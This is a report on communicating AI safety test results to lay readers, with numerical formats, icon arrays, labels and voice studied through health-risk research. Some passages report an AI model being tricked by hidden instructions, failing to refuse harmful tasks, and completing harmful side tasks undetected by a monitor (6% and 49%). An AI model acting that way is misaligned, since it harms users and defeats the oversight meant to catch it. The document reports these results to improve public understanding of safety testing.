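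AI disclosures often give risks out of different totals. In its Transparency Hub entry on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, Anthropic reports that attackers using hidden instructions had a 7.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. In the next paragraph, it reports that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeded in a different test. The first figure covers up to 15 attempts, while the second covers single attempts by different attackers. A reader who assumed that both figures measured the same thing could conclude that the model was either fairly easy or almost impossible to trick.

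Extra decimal places also make numbers harder to remember. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment in which people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number and less well with each added decimal place. Anthropic reports scores of 167.93 and 169.12 on its index of model capabilities, but 168 and 169 would serve most readers as well.

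### Absolute and relative change

Garcia-Retamero and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. Doctors and journalists have said that it reduces the risk of dying from the disease by 25%. In absolute terms, about 3 women in 1,000 die of the disease with screening and 4 in 1,000 without. Both statements are accurate, but the relative figure sounds far more impressive. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, rate the evidence for this effect as strong, although their rating for how effective a treatment seems rests on only two results.

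Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found no difference between health professionals and consumers in how the two formats affected them, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. It argues against giving relative figures alone, because they do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

*Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) tested two ways of stating a reduction in risk on 59 older adults and 112 university students in Berlin. Some participants read that aspirin reduced the risk of a stroke or heart attack by 13%. Others read that 8% of people who did not take aspirin had a stroke or heart attack, compared with 7% of those who did. Everyone then estimated how many people in 1,000 would have a stroke or heart attack with and without aspirin, and answered similar questions about two other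 treatments.

People given absolute figures were much more accurate. Their task was also easier, because they could turn 8% and 7% into 80 and 70, while people given the relative figure had to make up a starting figure and reduce it by 13%. The test is still fair, because someone who learns only that a developer has "cut failures by 13%" has no starting figure either.

### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of small figures, some of them coloured to show how many people or cases out of a fixed total have a particular outcome. In the Berlin experiment, a random half of the participants also saw two grids of 1,000 circles, one for people who had the treatment and one for people who did not. Black circles stood for those who became ill or died. The grids improved accuracy even when people already had the absolute figures, and they helped people with lower numeracy most.

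The less numerate students included anyone who answered up to 10 of the 12 questions on the numeracy test correctly, so the national samples are better evidence about the wider public. When the groups in the drug trial were of different sizes, icon arrays reduced wrong answers from 74% to 42% in the less numerate half and from 26% to 15% in the more numerate half. In a similar experiment with 96 Polish immigrants in Britain, icon arrays helped more when the text was in English than when it was in Polish, which makes them promising for notices whose readers are still learning the language.

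Still, two in five of the less numerate Americans and Germans got the answer wrong even when shown a grid. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues also note that how much a graph helps people depends on how well they read graphs. Bar graphs sometimes work better than icon arrays. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, understood risks better from bar graphs and preferred them.

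A picture can also change how serious a risk seems. In a second experiment, Galesic and colleagues asked the same people to rate the seriousness of invented cancers on a 15-point scale. The ratings averaged 10.3 with numbers and 9.1 with full grids, probably because a grid draws attention to the people who stay well. Pictures of only the affected people have the opposite effect, and Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence for both effects. A developer could therefore make the same failure rate look smaller with a full grid or larger by showing only the failures. The full grid is fairer because it includes the total, but the number should appear beside it.

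### Facts boxes

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth, designed a "drug facts box" for advertisements. The box is a short table that puts the results of people who took a drug beside those of people who did not. They tested it in two randomised trials, published in 2009.

In the heartburn trial, participants saw advertisements for two drugs under invented names. One drug worked much better than the other. According to Dartmouth Medicine, 70% of the 109 people given facts boxes recognised that this drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8% of the 122 given the standard list of risks and side effects. In the other trial, on drugs to prevent heart disease, 72% of people with the box could say how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9% of people without it.

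These are among the largest effects in the field, but layout explains only part of them. The standard list gave little information on how well the drugs worked, so the trials mostly compared having the key facts with not having them. Participants also answered by post, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, and this probably discouraged many weak readers from taking part.

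Anthropic's figures for Haiku 5.5 and its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, would fit a similar box:

| Out of 100 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests it did not refuse | 33 | 16 |
| Permitted security requests it did not help with | 11 | 1 |
| Harmful computer tasks it did not refuse | 41 | 17 |
| Attackers who tricked it within 15 tries | 83 | 7 |

Every row has the same total, and a lower number is always better. The row on permitted requests is like a row on a drug's side effects. It is needed because a model could score perfectly on refusing harmful requests by refusing everything. The evidence is weaker than the box suggests, though, because each row comes from a separate test, whereas a drug trial has the same 100 people in every row. The coding rows are based on only 61 harmful and 61 permitted requests, which Anthropic ran ten times each. The tests also left out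 the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products.

### Words such as "unlikely"

If developers describe risks in words instead of numbers, readers have to guess the probabilities. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Volunteers in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages, gave the probability they thought each sentence conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Printing the range beside the term in each sentence worked better than leaving people to consult a table of definitions.

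Specialists, too, may not use "likely" in its dictionary sense. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a 2025 study in Scotland, used several question formats to ask what the word meant. When asked for a frequency, 54% of the scale's users and 53% of forecasters gave a figure of 50% or less. Only 16 to 18% of users did so when asked how certain they were or what the percentage chance was.

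People usually overestimate the risk of a side effect when it is described in words. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014), a review of ten randomised trials, found this effect for common verbal terms. In European medicine leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, which is much rarer than most readers assume. Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that such words also have more effect than numbers on what people intend to do.

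### An election test, restated

Nobody appears to have tested any of these formats on people reading the results of AI safety tests. The advice to match totals and give absolute figures probably carries over, because the arithmetic is the same in any subject. Findings about what people decide are less certain to carry over, because a patient choosing a pill has a clearer decision to make than someone reading about a chatbot.

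One of Anthropic's tests of Haiku 5.5 shows why the choice of format matters. An AI model played a user who tried, over several messages, to get Claude to break Anthropic's rules on elections, for example by writing false information about how to vote. When Anthropic ran the test through the API, the service other companies use to build Claude into their products, Haiku 5.5 responded appropriately from start to finish in 99% of the conversations, compared with 93% for Haiku 4.5.

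| Format | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 93 in 100 | 99 in 100 | Both models are very good, and little has changed |
| Failures | 7 in 100 | 1 in 100 | Both models can fail, and the new one does so much less |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 14 | 1 in 100 | Failure is a real danger, and a hasty reader may think 100 is worse than 14 |
| Ratio of successes | | 6% more successes | The improvement is small |
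| Ratio of failures | | 86% fewer failures | The improvement is huge |

The differences in impression are predictions based on the health research. In all 11 results on good outcomes that Ancker and colleagues considered, success seemed more likely when the writer gave the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. The evidence for bad outcomes was only moderate.

Failures out of 100 are the best choice here. People overseeing a developer mainly want to know how often its safeguards fail, and the drop from 7 to 1 is easier to see than the rise from 93 to 99. The ratio of failures shows the improvement too, but it would be the same if failures had fallen from 70 in 100 to 10. The successes should follow in a second sentence, so that nobody has to work them out. Few health writers do this. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198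 guides for patients and found only 10 that gave the same risk both ways. A notice might read:

> We tested what happens when someone keeps trying to make a model break our election rules. Haiku 4.5 gave at least one bad answer in 7 out of 100 of these conversations and did what it should in the other 93. Haiku 5.5 gave at least one bad answer in 1 out of 100 and did what it should in the other 99.

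An icon array could go underneath, with black circles for the conversations that went wrong:

```
Haiku 4.5       Haiku 5.5
●●●●●●●○○○      ●○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
○○○○○○○○○○      ○○○○○○○○○○
```

Rounding can also change ratios a lot when failures are rare. Haiku 5.5's reported 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, and Haiku 4.5's 93% anything from 92.5% to 93.5%, so Haiku 4.5 might have failed anywhere from about 4 to 15 times as often. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Haiku 5.5 scored 98%. Someone could announce that it fails "twice as often" there as through the API, although the reported difference is one conversation in 100 and may be mostly rounding.

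#### What the figure leaves out

Anthropic's summary does not give the number of conversations. If there were 100, one failure would mean the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5 in 100. In a separate test with single messages, Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests, but a model that failed 1 time in 100 would still have about a 5 in 100 chance of passing all 300.

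The conversations were also simulated, and in every one the "user" was trying to cause trouble. Haiku 5.5's failure rate of 1 in 100 therefore doesn't apply to ordinary chats about an election, though a reader could easily think it does. If one real election conversation in 1,000 involved an attempt like those in the test, a million conversations would include 1,000 attempts. Haiku 5.5 would fail in about 10 of them, or 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, and Haiku 4.5 would fail in about 70.

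But determined people try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With Haiku 4.5, that chance would be 52%. Real attempts are not independent, because a person may learn from failures, which raises the chance of success, or keep repeating a trick that never works, which lowers it. Anthropic also says it monitors models in use for election-related abuse, which could catch some of what the model lets through.

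The test also doesn't cover factual mistakes, such as giving a voter the wrong closing time for a polling station. Readers can't safely compare the result with older ones either. Anthropic earlier reported 94% for Claude Opus 4.7 in simulated conversations about influence operations, but it introduced a new set of long election conversations with Claude Opus 5. The 99% for Haiku 5.5, a small model, therefore doesn't show that it performs better than Opus 4.7.

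### Severe risks with no known frequency

The election test produced failures that people could count, but Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives no number for the risk that a model causes a catastrophe by acting in ways its developer did not intend. It describes that risk only as "low".

An icon array, a grid of circles with the affected cases in black, would not help people understand the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. It needs a set of similar cases with known outcomes, and nobody has such a record for 10,000 comparable models. A grid with one black circle would make an expert's judgement look like a count of real cases. It would also hide disagreement between experts. If one put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 50, a grid based on their average would show about 1 in 100, which is neither expert's estimate.

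Some related results are counts, so they can be shown in a grid. Anthropic tested whether models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. On one test where the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 49%. These figures measure how well a model can evade a monitor when told to, and nobody knows how to convert them into the chance of a catastrophe.

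A single word can also combine two different things, how probable an event is and how sure the developer is of its estimate. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" because it had become less certain, which is a legitimate reason. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its analysis is right and the risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks the risk is 1 in 100 if the analysis is wrong. Its overall estimate is

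0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about 1 in 900. If its confidence in the analysis falls to 80%, the estimate rises to about 1 in 480, although nothing about the model has changed. Readers should learn which of the two has moved, because more testing might settle a doubt about the analysis but would not remove a danger that the developer already understands. The IPCC reports likelihood and confidence separately for this reason.

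#### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

The best-known evidence is fairly reassuring for developers who worry that people will stop believing them if they admit how little they know. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, using facts such as unemployment and migration figures. Some participants saw a single number, some saw it with a range, and others read that the true figure could be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

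The health reviews are less help, because Ancker and colleagues found only five results on uncertainty and trust, too few for any conclusion. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, a report of two randomised trials, tested comprehension instead. Plain wording helped people grasp how sure they could be of a medical finding, though most still got it wrong. Adding a margin of error made them think the evidence was weaker than it was.

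All of these studies dealt with measured quantities. Nobody seems to have tested whether people trust a developer more or less when it admits that it cannot quantify the risk of a catastrophe. A small loss of trust might also be the right response to weak evidence.

#### Ways to say more than "low"

A developer could define words such as "unlikely" as ranges of probability, as the IPCC does. The definition has to appear next to the word, because organisations define the same word differently. "Unlikely" means 0 to 33% on the IPCC's scale and roughly 25 to 35% on the one that British intelligence analysts use. Scales like these are too coarse for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, so a risk of 1 in 200 would get the same label as a risk of 1 in a million. A developer that can't defend narrower bands could define its ratings by evidence instead.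 "Low" might mean that its tests found no way for the model to cause a catastrophe but could not rule one out.

Disclosures could also use comparisons. Health writers sometimes compare the risk of a disease with that of a car accident, but this seems to make little difference to how probable people think the disease is. For AI, the comparison would also be misleading, because insurers have counted car accidents and there is no similar count for AI risks. Comparing the rating with the developer's previous one is safer and shows the public whether things are getting better or worse.

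A scenario can explain "catastrophic harm" to someone who has never thought about it by describing what the model would have to do and which safeguards would have to fail. But stories make events seem more probable. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence of this for accounts of individual patients. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America, even though the second includes the first and so must be at least as probable. A developer that uses a scenario should say that it is one example and that each further detail makes it less probable.

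Finally, a developer can report who disagrees. This has a cost, because a 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that news of disagreement among experts tended to have worse effects on audiences than error ranges did. It is still worth including when the rating is the company's own judgement, since a reader who cannot use the full report has no other way of knowing that informed people dispute it. An imaginary developer might put these pieces together like this:

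> We rate the risk of a catastrophe as "low". That means we found no way for this model to cause one in our tests, but we could have missed something. Last year we rated the risk "very low". We raised the rating because our models did things in tests that we did not expect. This is our own judgement. Two of the five outside experts who checked our work think the risk is higher.

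## Using labels, pictures, speech and video

Plain wording and well-chosen numbers help only people who read them. Labels shorten the text, pictures can replace some of it, and recordings can replace all of it. But people can misread a picture as confidently as a sentence, and each of these formats leaves out information that a printed page can include.

### Labels

A label is a short summary with a fixed layout, so anyone who has learned to read one can read the others and compare two products without studying either in depth. But a label has little room for reasons or for facts that matter for only one product.

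The privacy "nutrition label" is the closest precedent for a label on AI. Patrick Kelley, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a grid with types of data down the side and uses of the data across the top. A dark red square means the company uses the data that way, and a light blue one means it does not. In 2010 they randomly assigned 764 people to one of five formats. According to Privacy Patterns' *Privacy Labels*, an entry in a catalogue of privacy designs, people did best with the label, followed by a shorter table and a short text. A layered notice, which some regulators recommend, did no better than the company's full policy when the wording stayed the same, but only 78 people saw the layered notice.

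Tables also did well in research for the US government. Out-Law News reports that 1,000 people had to make a choice using only sample privacy notices, and that a table led to better choices than prose or the clauses companies normally used.

But a standard format does not guarantee understanding. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, by McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, tested three formats on 749 people in 2009. People could not reliably work out a company's practices from any of them, and better readability scores did not lead to better answers.

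#### Labels in the app stores

Apple put privacy labels in its app store at the end of 2020, and Google followed in 2022. Cranor, who had worked on such labels for two decades, wrote in Communications of the ACM that Apple's and Google's versions had disappointed her.

Many of the labels were wrong. One study of apps in the German app store found that at least 16% sent data to third parties without mentioning it on the label. Some developers may have lied, but others made honest mistakes. Cranor's team watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. Many left things out because they misunderstood Apple's terms or did not know what data the ready-made software inside their apps collected.

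More than a year after the labels launched, most of the 24 iPhone users the team interviewed did not know they existed, probably because they are some way down the page. Many also misunderstood the word "tracking", which they thought meant following their location or the websites they visited. Apple used it to mean linking their data with other companies' data for advertising, or sharing it with data brokers.

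A better layout solves part of the problem. In *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable*, Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues (2024) rearranged Apple's long privacy label into a coloured grid and randomly gave 200 iPhone users one version or the other. Each person answered 12 questions about two real apps. People with Apple's label got 5.1 wrong on average, while those with the grid got 2.7 wrong and finished about two and a half minutes sooner.

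The grid helped when the right answer was that an app did not collect something. It marked the item with a grey square, while Apple's label left the item out, so people had to read the whole label to be sure. Fewer than 40% of people with Apple's label correctly answered that the payment app Venmo did not use their location for other companies' advertising. An AI label that leaves out a risk would create the same doubt, because readers could not tell whether the developer had found no problem or had never looked.

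The grid's colours caused new mistakes. It used salmon where an app collected only some of the data in a category, and 31% of the people using the grid did not understand that salmon meant less data than red. Everyone in the experiment was fluent in English and had completed an average of more than 1,200 online tasks before it. People who rarely fill in forms would probably have made more mistakes with both versions.

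#### What makes a food label work

Food labels inspired these designs, though Cranor notes that the labels have had only a modest effect on what people eat and are most helpful to people already interested in nutrition. Food labels work as well as they do because a gram of sugar is the same in every packet, the law fixes what the label must list, and a laboratory can check the amounts. Under American rules, a label that gives 10 grams of sugar is unlawful if the food contains more than 12.

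People can benefit from a label they never read. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of many studies and found that labelling reduced the calories people consumed by about 7%, and that manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. Customers ate the changed products whether or not they had read the label.

Unlike a table of nutrients, a warning label only has to make someone stop and think. Low literacy is widespread in Chile, which since 2016 has required a black octagon on packaged food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2020) estimated that purchases of drinks with a warning fell by about 24%. The same law restricted advertising to children and sales in schools, so the octagon may account for only part of the fall.

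#### Labels for AI

In 2024 the NTIA suggested an AI "nutritional label" as a brief, standardised way to give the public the most important information about a model. The American software company Twilio had already designed one, called "AI Nutrition Facts". *Impact Assessment Card* says Twilio's label covers matters such as the type of model, the use and storage of data, and human oversight. A company can state these facts without testing the system, and they do not show how often it makes mistakes.

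AI labels have no standard unit like the gram on food labels. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of easy test questions and 20% of hard ones. A developer that tests it on 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones will report about 4 failures in 100. A developer that uses 50 of each will report about 11 for the same model. Two accurate labels could therefore make the less safe of two models look safer. Developers also vary in what they disclose. NTIA notes that Meta broke down the training data of its LLaMA model by source, with percentages, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a "new mix" from public sources.

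Outside checks are also missing, since developers run most of their tests themselves. Singapore's cybersecurity label for devices such as routers shows that outside checks are possible for digital products. It has four levels, and a manufacturer can reach the top two only if an independent laboratory tests the device. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes an AI label that is based on a shared set of tests of how models affect people and links each result to its evidence. Shared tests would make results comparable across developers, as long as no developer trained its models to pass them.

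There are few trials with readers. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people discussed prototype labels that graded models on a coloured scale. One interviewee called the labels "very consumer-friendly" but doubted that people who knew nothing about machine learning would understand them. Others questioned whether the measurements captured what using a model is like.

The proposed Impact Assessment Card has had a stronger test. Its designers gave 235 people, including members of the public, either the card or a full report and asked them to write an email for or against an AI system. People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that a short summary can help someone take part in a debate, but the test required writing an email, so it provides little evidence about people who avoid writing.

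Labels on AI-made pictures and videos are simpler, but their wording still matters. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 5,000 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China on what various labels meant. People took "AI generated" to describe how the content was made, and "manipulated" to mean that it was misleading. A label that names only the technology can therefore fail to warn people of deception.

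### Pictures and comics

Pictures work well for objects, places and actions, such as pressing a particular button. They are poor at conveying "not", "if", "because" and "probably", and explanations of AI risk need all four.

The strongest results come from health instructions. Peter Houts and colleagues (2001) explained 236 instructions for managing symptoms to 21 adults who read poorly, using a simple drawing for each. The participants recalled the meaning of 85% immediately and 71% four weeks later. They could see the drawings during both tests, and the study had no comparison group without drawings. The drawings thus served as notes for people who would struggle to take their own. In an earlier experiment, college students remembered 85% of spoken instructions with drawings and 14% without.

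Cartoons can also get people to read the words beside them. Chris Delp and Jeffrey Jones (1996) gave 234 emergency patients instructions for looking after a wound, with or without cartoons. Three days later, 98% of those given cartoons had read the instructions, compared with 79% of the others. Among those given cartoons, 46% could answer every question about them, compared with 6% of the others.

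Comics work well for showing AI failures that happen to a particular person. *Impact Assessment Card* mentions the AI Failure Cards, in which readers without technical training see comic strips of real failures and suggest how to prevent them. A strip could show a shop's camera mistaking a customer for a thief, a guard stopping her, and the customer asking for a person to check. But it wouldn't show how often this happens, so it needs a count of such cases beside it.

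More lifelike pictures are not always clearer. Indrani Medhi, Aman Prasad and Kentaro Toyama (2007) tested ways of presenting health symptoms to 200 people in India who could not read. They used text, drawings, photographs, animation or video, each with and without a voice. Richer formats were no better overall. The voice generally helped people understand faster, but sound and pictures together sometimes confused them.

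Pictures also depend on shared conventions. In South Africa, Ros Dowse and Martina Ehlers (2001) tested American medicine symbols and versions redrawn with help from local people on 46 Xhosa speakers with little schooling, who understood the local versions better. Even within one country, pictures may need words beside them. When Hana Habib and colleagues (2021) tested icons for Californians' right to stop companies selling their data, people needed a phrase beside the icons to understand the choice.

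The American standard for safety symbols offers a useful test for icons on AI notices, including those EU law allows for. At least 85% of participants should understand the symbol, and no more than 5% should make a dangerous mistake, such as taking it to mean the opposite. A tick meant to show that a developer has published its test results could meet the 85% threshold and still fail if 10% of participants took it as official approval. Designers should repeat the test in each country and language, and should test weak readers as a separate group.

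### Speech and video

Speech can reach people who cannot read at all, and in a live conversation they can ask questions. Much of the best evidence comes from phone services in South Asia. In a study of 58 people in India who could read little or nothing, Medhi and colleagues (2009) compared three ways of sending money by mobile phone: text menus, a spoken dialogue, and pictures with a recorded voice. Participants strongly preferred the two versions without text. They completed more tasks with the pictures and voice, but were faster and needed less help with the spoken dialogue.

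It is unclear whether callers should speak or press keys. Neil Patel and colleagues (2009) found that 45 farmers in Gujarat, especially those with less schooling, completed more tasks on a recorded phone service by pressing keys than by speaking. Jahanzeb Sherwani and colleagues (2009) found the opposite when they tested health workers in Pakistan on a speech system, which they considered better designed. A public body would need to test its own service in the callers' dialect.

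People with low literacy can still be at a disadvantage when a system uses no text. In Sherwani's study, they did worse than others whether they spoke or pressed keys. Medhi and colleagues (2013) gave 60 people from low-income communities in India a screen without text, and found that weak readers had more trouble finding items in nested menus. A phone line about AI decisions should therefore have very few menus, or have a person answer the call.

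Speech also has drawbacks that print does not. At 150 words a minute, a fairly typical speaking pace, the 500-word summary of the Opus 4.8 system card takes more than three minutes to hear and about two to read. Hearing the whole card would take nearly eight hours. A reader can jump to a heading or look back at a number, but a listener has to wait for the right passage and remember it. A caller may also have no proof of what the office told her.

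Video can show how a system works and add a voice for people who can't read the captions, but its effect on understanding seems small. Anneliese Synnot and colleagues (2014) reviewed 16 studies of audio-visual consent material for medical trials, with 1,884 participants, and concluded from weak evidence that it might improve knowledge slightly.

A video can change a decision more than it improves understanding. Angelo Volandes and colleagues (2009) asked 200 older adults what care they would want if they developed advanced dementia. Of those who heard only a spoken description, 64% chose comfort care over treatment to prolong life, compared with 86% of those who also saw a two-minute video of a patient. The video may have helped people imagine the disease properly, or its images may have swayed them. An AI developer's video of cheerful customers would raise the same doubt, so someone other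 than the developer should choose what a public video shows.

#### Voice assistants

Voice services that use AI models are far more flexible than recorded menus. Jugalbandi, a service launched in India in 2023, lets people ask about government benefits in a WhatsApp voice message and hear the answer in their own language. *ASHABot* (2024) describes an AI chatbot on WhatsApp for Indian community health workers, who asked it basic or sensitive questions that they hesitated to ask their supervisors. People who hide their difficulty with reading may also value being able to ask questions privately.

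A voice assistant can mishear the question. Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition from five large American companies and found that it got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but a weak reader will still find it hard to catch a mistake that shows up only in an on-screen transcript. The assistant could repeat the question aloud and wait for the user to confirm it before answering. The answer may also be wrong, as with any AI-written text, and someone who only hears it can't easily compare it with the source.

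### Explaining AI decisions to people with little schooling

Researchers have built many tools that explain why an AI system reached a particular result, but have seldom tested them on people with little education. The most detailed work comes from two studies of community health workers in rural India. These women have a few weeks of medical training, visit families at home, and increasingly use AI tools.

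In *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), 21 health workers watched a two-and-a-half-minute video in Hindi and then talked to a researcher by phone. In the video, a health worker scans a sick baby with a phone, and an AI app diagnoses pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes makes mistakes, and most participants saw a version in which the mother distrusts it. Even so, many assumed that the machine knew more than they did. They felt they could spot its mistakes. They said they would usually deal with one by running the app again until it gave the diagnosis they believed was right, which would hide an error without showing whether the app or the health worker had made it.

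The later study, *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), tested explanations. The researchers asked 35 health workers to photograph a baby doll, painted yellow, with an app that seemed to diagnose jaundice but was a mock-up with results chosen in advance. After each result, the app showed two kinds of picture based on methods popular with engineers, which highlight the parts of an image that count most towards a result. The team had translated the text into Hindi and removed the colour red, because red means danger in health campaigns.

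All 35 struggled. Their mistakes show how much a picture leaves to guesswork:

| What the app showed | What it meant | What some health workers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow patches on the baby | These areas counted most towards the result | These areas had jaundice |
| A bar shading from grey to yellow | How much each area counted | How severe the disease was |
| Several pictures of one baby | The evidence for each possible result | A baby getting better or worse over time |
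| Pictures of different sizes | How confident the app was | Children of different ages |
| "95%" | The app's confidence in its result | A body temperature |

Only one of the 35 could use the coloured bar. The researchers kept changing the design. Replacing colours with outlines and short labels helped a few people, one of whom explained correctly that the circled areas had given the computer more information than the rest of the body. But most looked only at the picture until someone asked them to read the labels.

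The explanations also strengthened the health workers' trust in the app, even though the workers had misunderstood them. One said that "a machine can never be wrong", and some doubted themselves when a picture contradicted what they knew about jaundice. A translation that the researchers saw as a problem gave one woman a useful doubt that most of the others lacked. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" can also mean "prophecy", and she concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one.

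These women could read. Thirteen had finished middle school, 15 high school, and seven had degrees. The study is therefore better evidence about unfamiliarity with AI and charts than about low literacy, and people who read poorly might find the same screens even harder. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether a spoken explanation would have worked better. Nearly all the women still wanted explanations, partly to learn from them and partly to answer parents' questions.

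#### How little else there is

Okolo and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only a handful of studies of AI explanations with users in poorer countries. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, reviewed 58 studies of ordinary users and sorted what people need from an explanation into format, completeness, accuracy and being up to date, with no heading for reading ability. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles. Their example of voice output concerns how far people trusted a virtual agent, not how well they understood it. No published study appears to have tested AI explanations on people who cannot read.

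A recent comparison of voice and text had no human participants. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, simulated 360 explanations and scored each one with a formula:

comprehension efficiency = share of the information retained ÷ mental effort.

Text scored higher than voice, but voice brought simulated trust closer to the system's actual reliability. The researchers had to assume how much effort each format takes, so the result largely reflects their assumptions. Someone who cannot read would retain almost nothing from text, so voice would score much higher for them.

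Experiments with other groups give some hints. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people AI advice on meals for diabetes. When the advice was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had first got right. Adding a text explanation or the system's level of confidence led to better decisions, while simple visual explanations did not significantly improve trust. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), explanations improved personnel managers' ratings of a recruitment tool only if the managers already knew a fair amount about AI. These managers presumably read well, so good reading skills alone are not enough.

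Some explanations describe what would have changed a result, for example "you would have got the loan if you had earned $200 more a month". They deserve particular caution because the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that they might satisfy the law. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, participants reported understanding less with this kind of explanation, though six found it helpful and easy to read. Eleven praised explanations that showed similar applications. However, the participants were judging other people's loans, and someone who has been refused a loan may care more about what she could change.

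Conversation is a promising alternative because people can ask about anything they don't understand. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares a chat assistant with a dashboard of charts, but only five of its ten participants completed the study properly, and all of them were health workers or students.

### Choosing a format by task

The right format depends on what the person has to do next.

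| Task | Main format | What to add | Mistake to test for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | A bold symbol with two or three words, at the moment of use | A spoken version, and where to get help | Taking the symbol as a sign of approval |
| Compare | A label with the same rows, units and tests for every product | An outside check, and a mark for "not tested" | Reading a missing result as good news |
| Explain a decision | A conversation, in person or by phone | A short letter with the facts the office used | Believing that the computer cannot be wrong |
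| Support an appeal | A dated letter or message that the person can keep | Someone to read it aloud and help with the reply | Missing the deadline or sending the wrong evidence |

Evidence from food and privacy labels gives fairly good support to the formats for warning and comparing. The case for explaining decisions through conversation rests mostly on the failure of pictures in India and the known advantages of being able to ask questions, so an office should try it with a small group of claimants first. An appeal needs print even when the claimant cannot read it, because an adviser or a tribunal will need to read it. If the office also explains the decision by phone, it should send the claimant a recording or a written note of the call, with the date and the name of the person she spoke to.

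## Consulting people without relying on reading

Spoken explanations and good labels help people understand what a government or company has already decided. Taking part in the decision usually requires more reading, and also writing. A public body that consults on AI policy typically publishes a long document with a list of questions and asks for written answers. Someone who reads poorly has to find the document, understand it and write a reply that officials will take seriously.

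### Who answers a written consultation

In 2023 the NTIA asked the American public how to hold AI systems and their makers to account. It received more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations. Companies and trade associations sent nearly half of the organisations' comments. The individuals amount to about one American adult in 200,000. Without knowing their schooling, no one can say how far they differed from everyone else.

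A Swiss exercise shows the filtering more clearly because its organisers recorded people's education at several stages. In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents study an issue over several days and agree on recommendations. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers posted letters to 7,000 random addresses, asking people to fill in an online questionnaire. Only 734 did, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. Of those who answered, 44.0% had a higher education qualification, compared with 49.2% of the volunteers. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt unfamiliar with AI.

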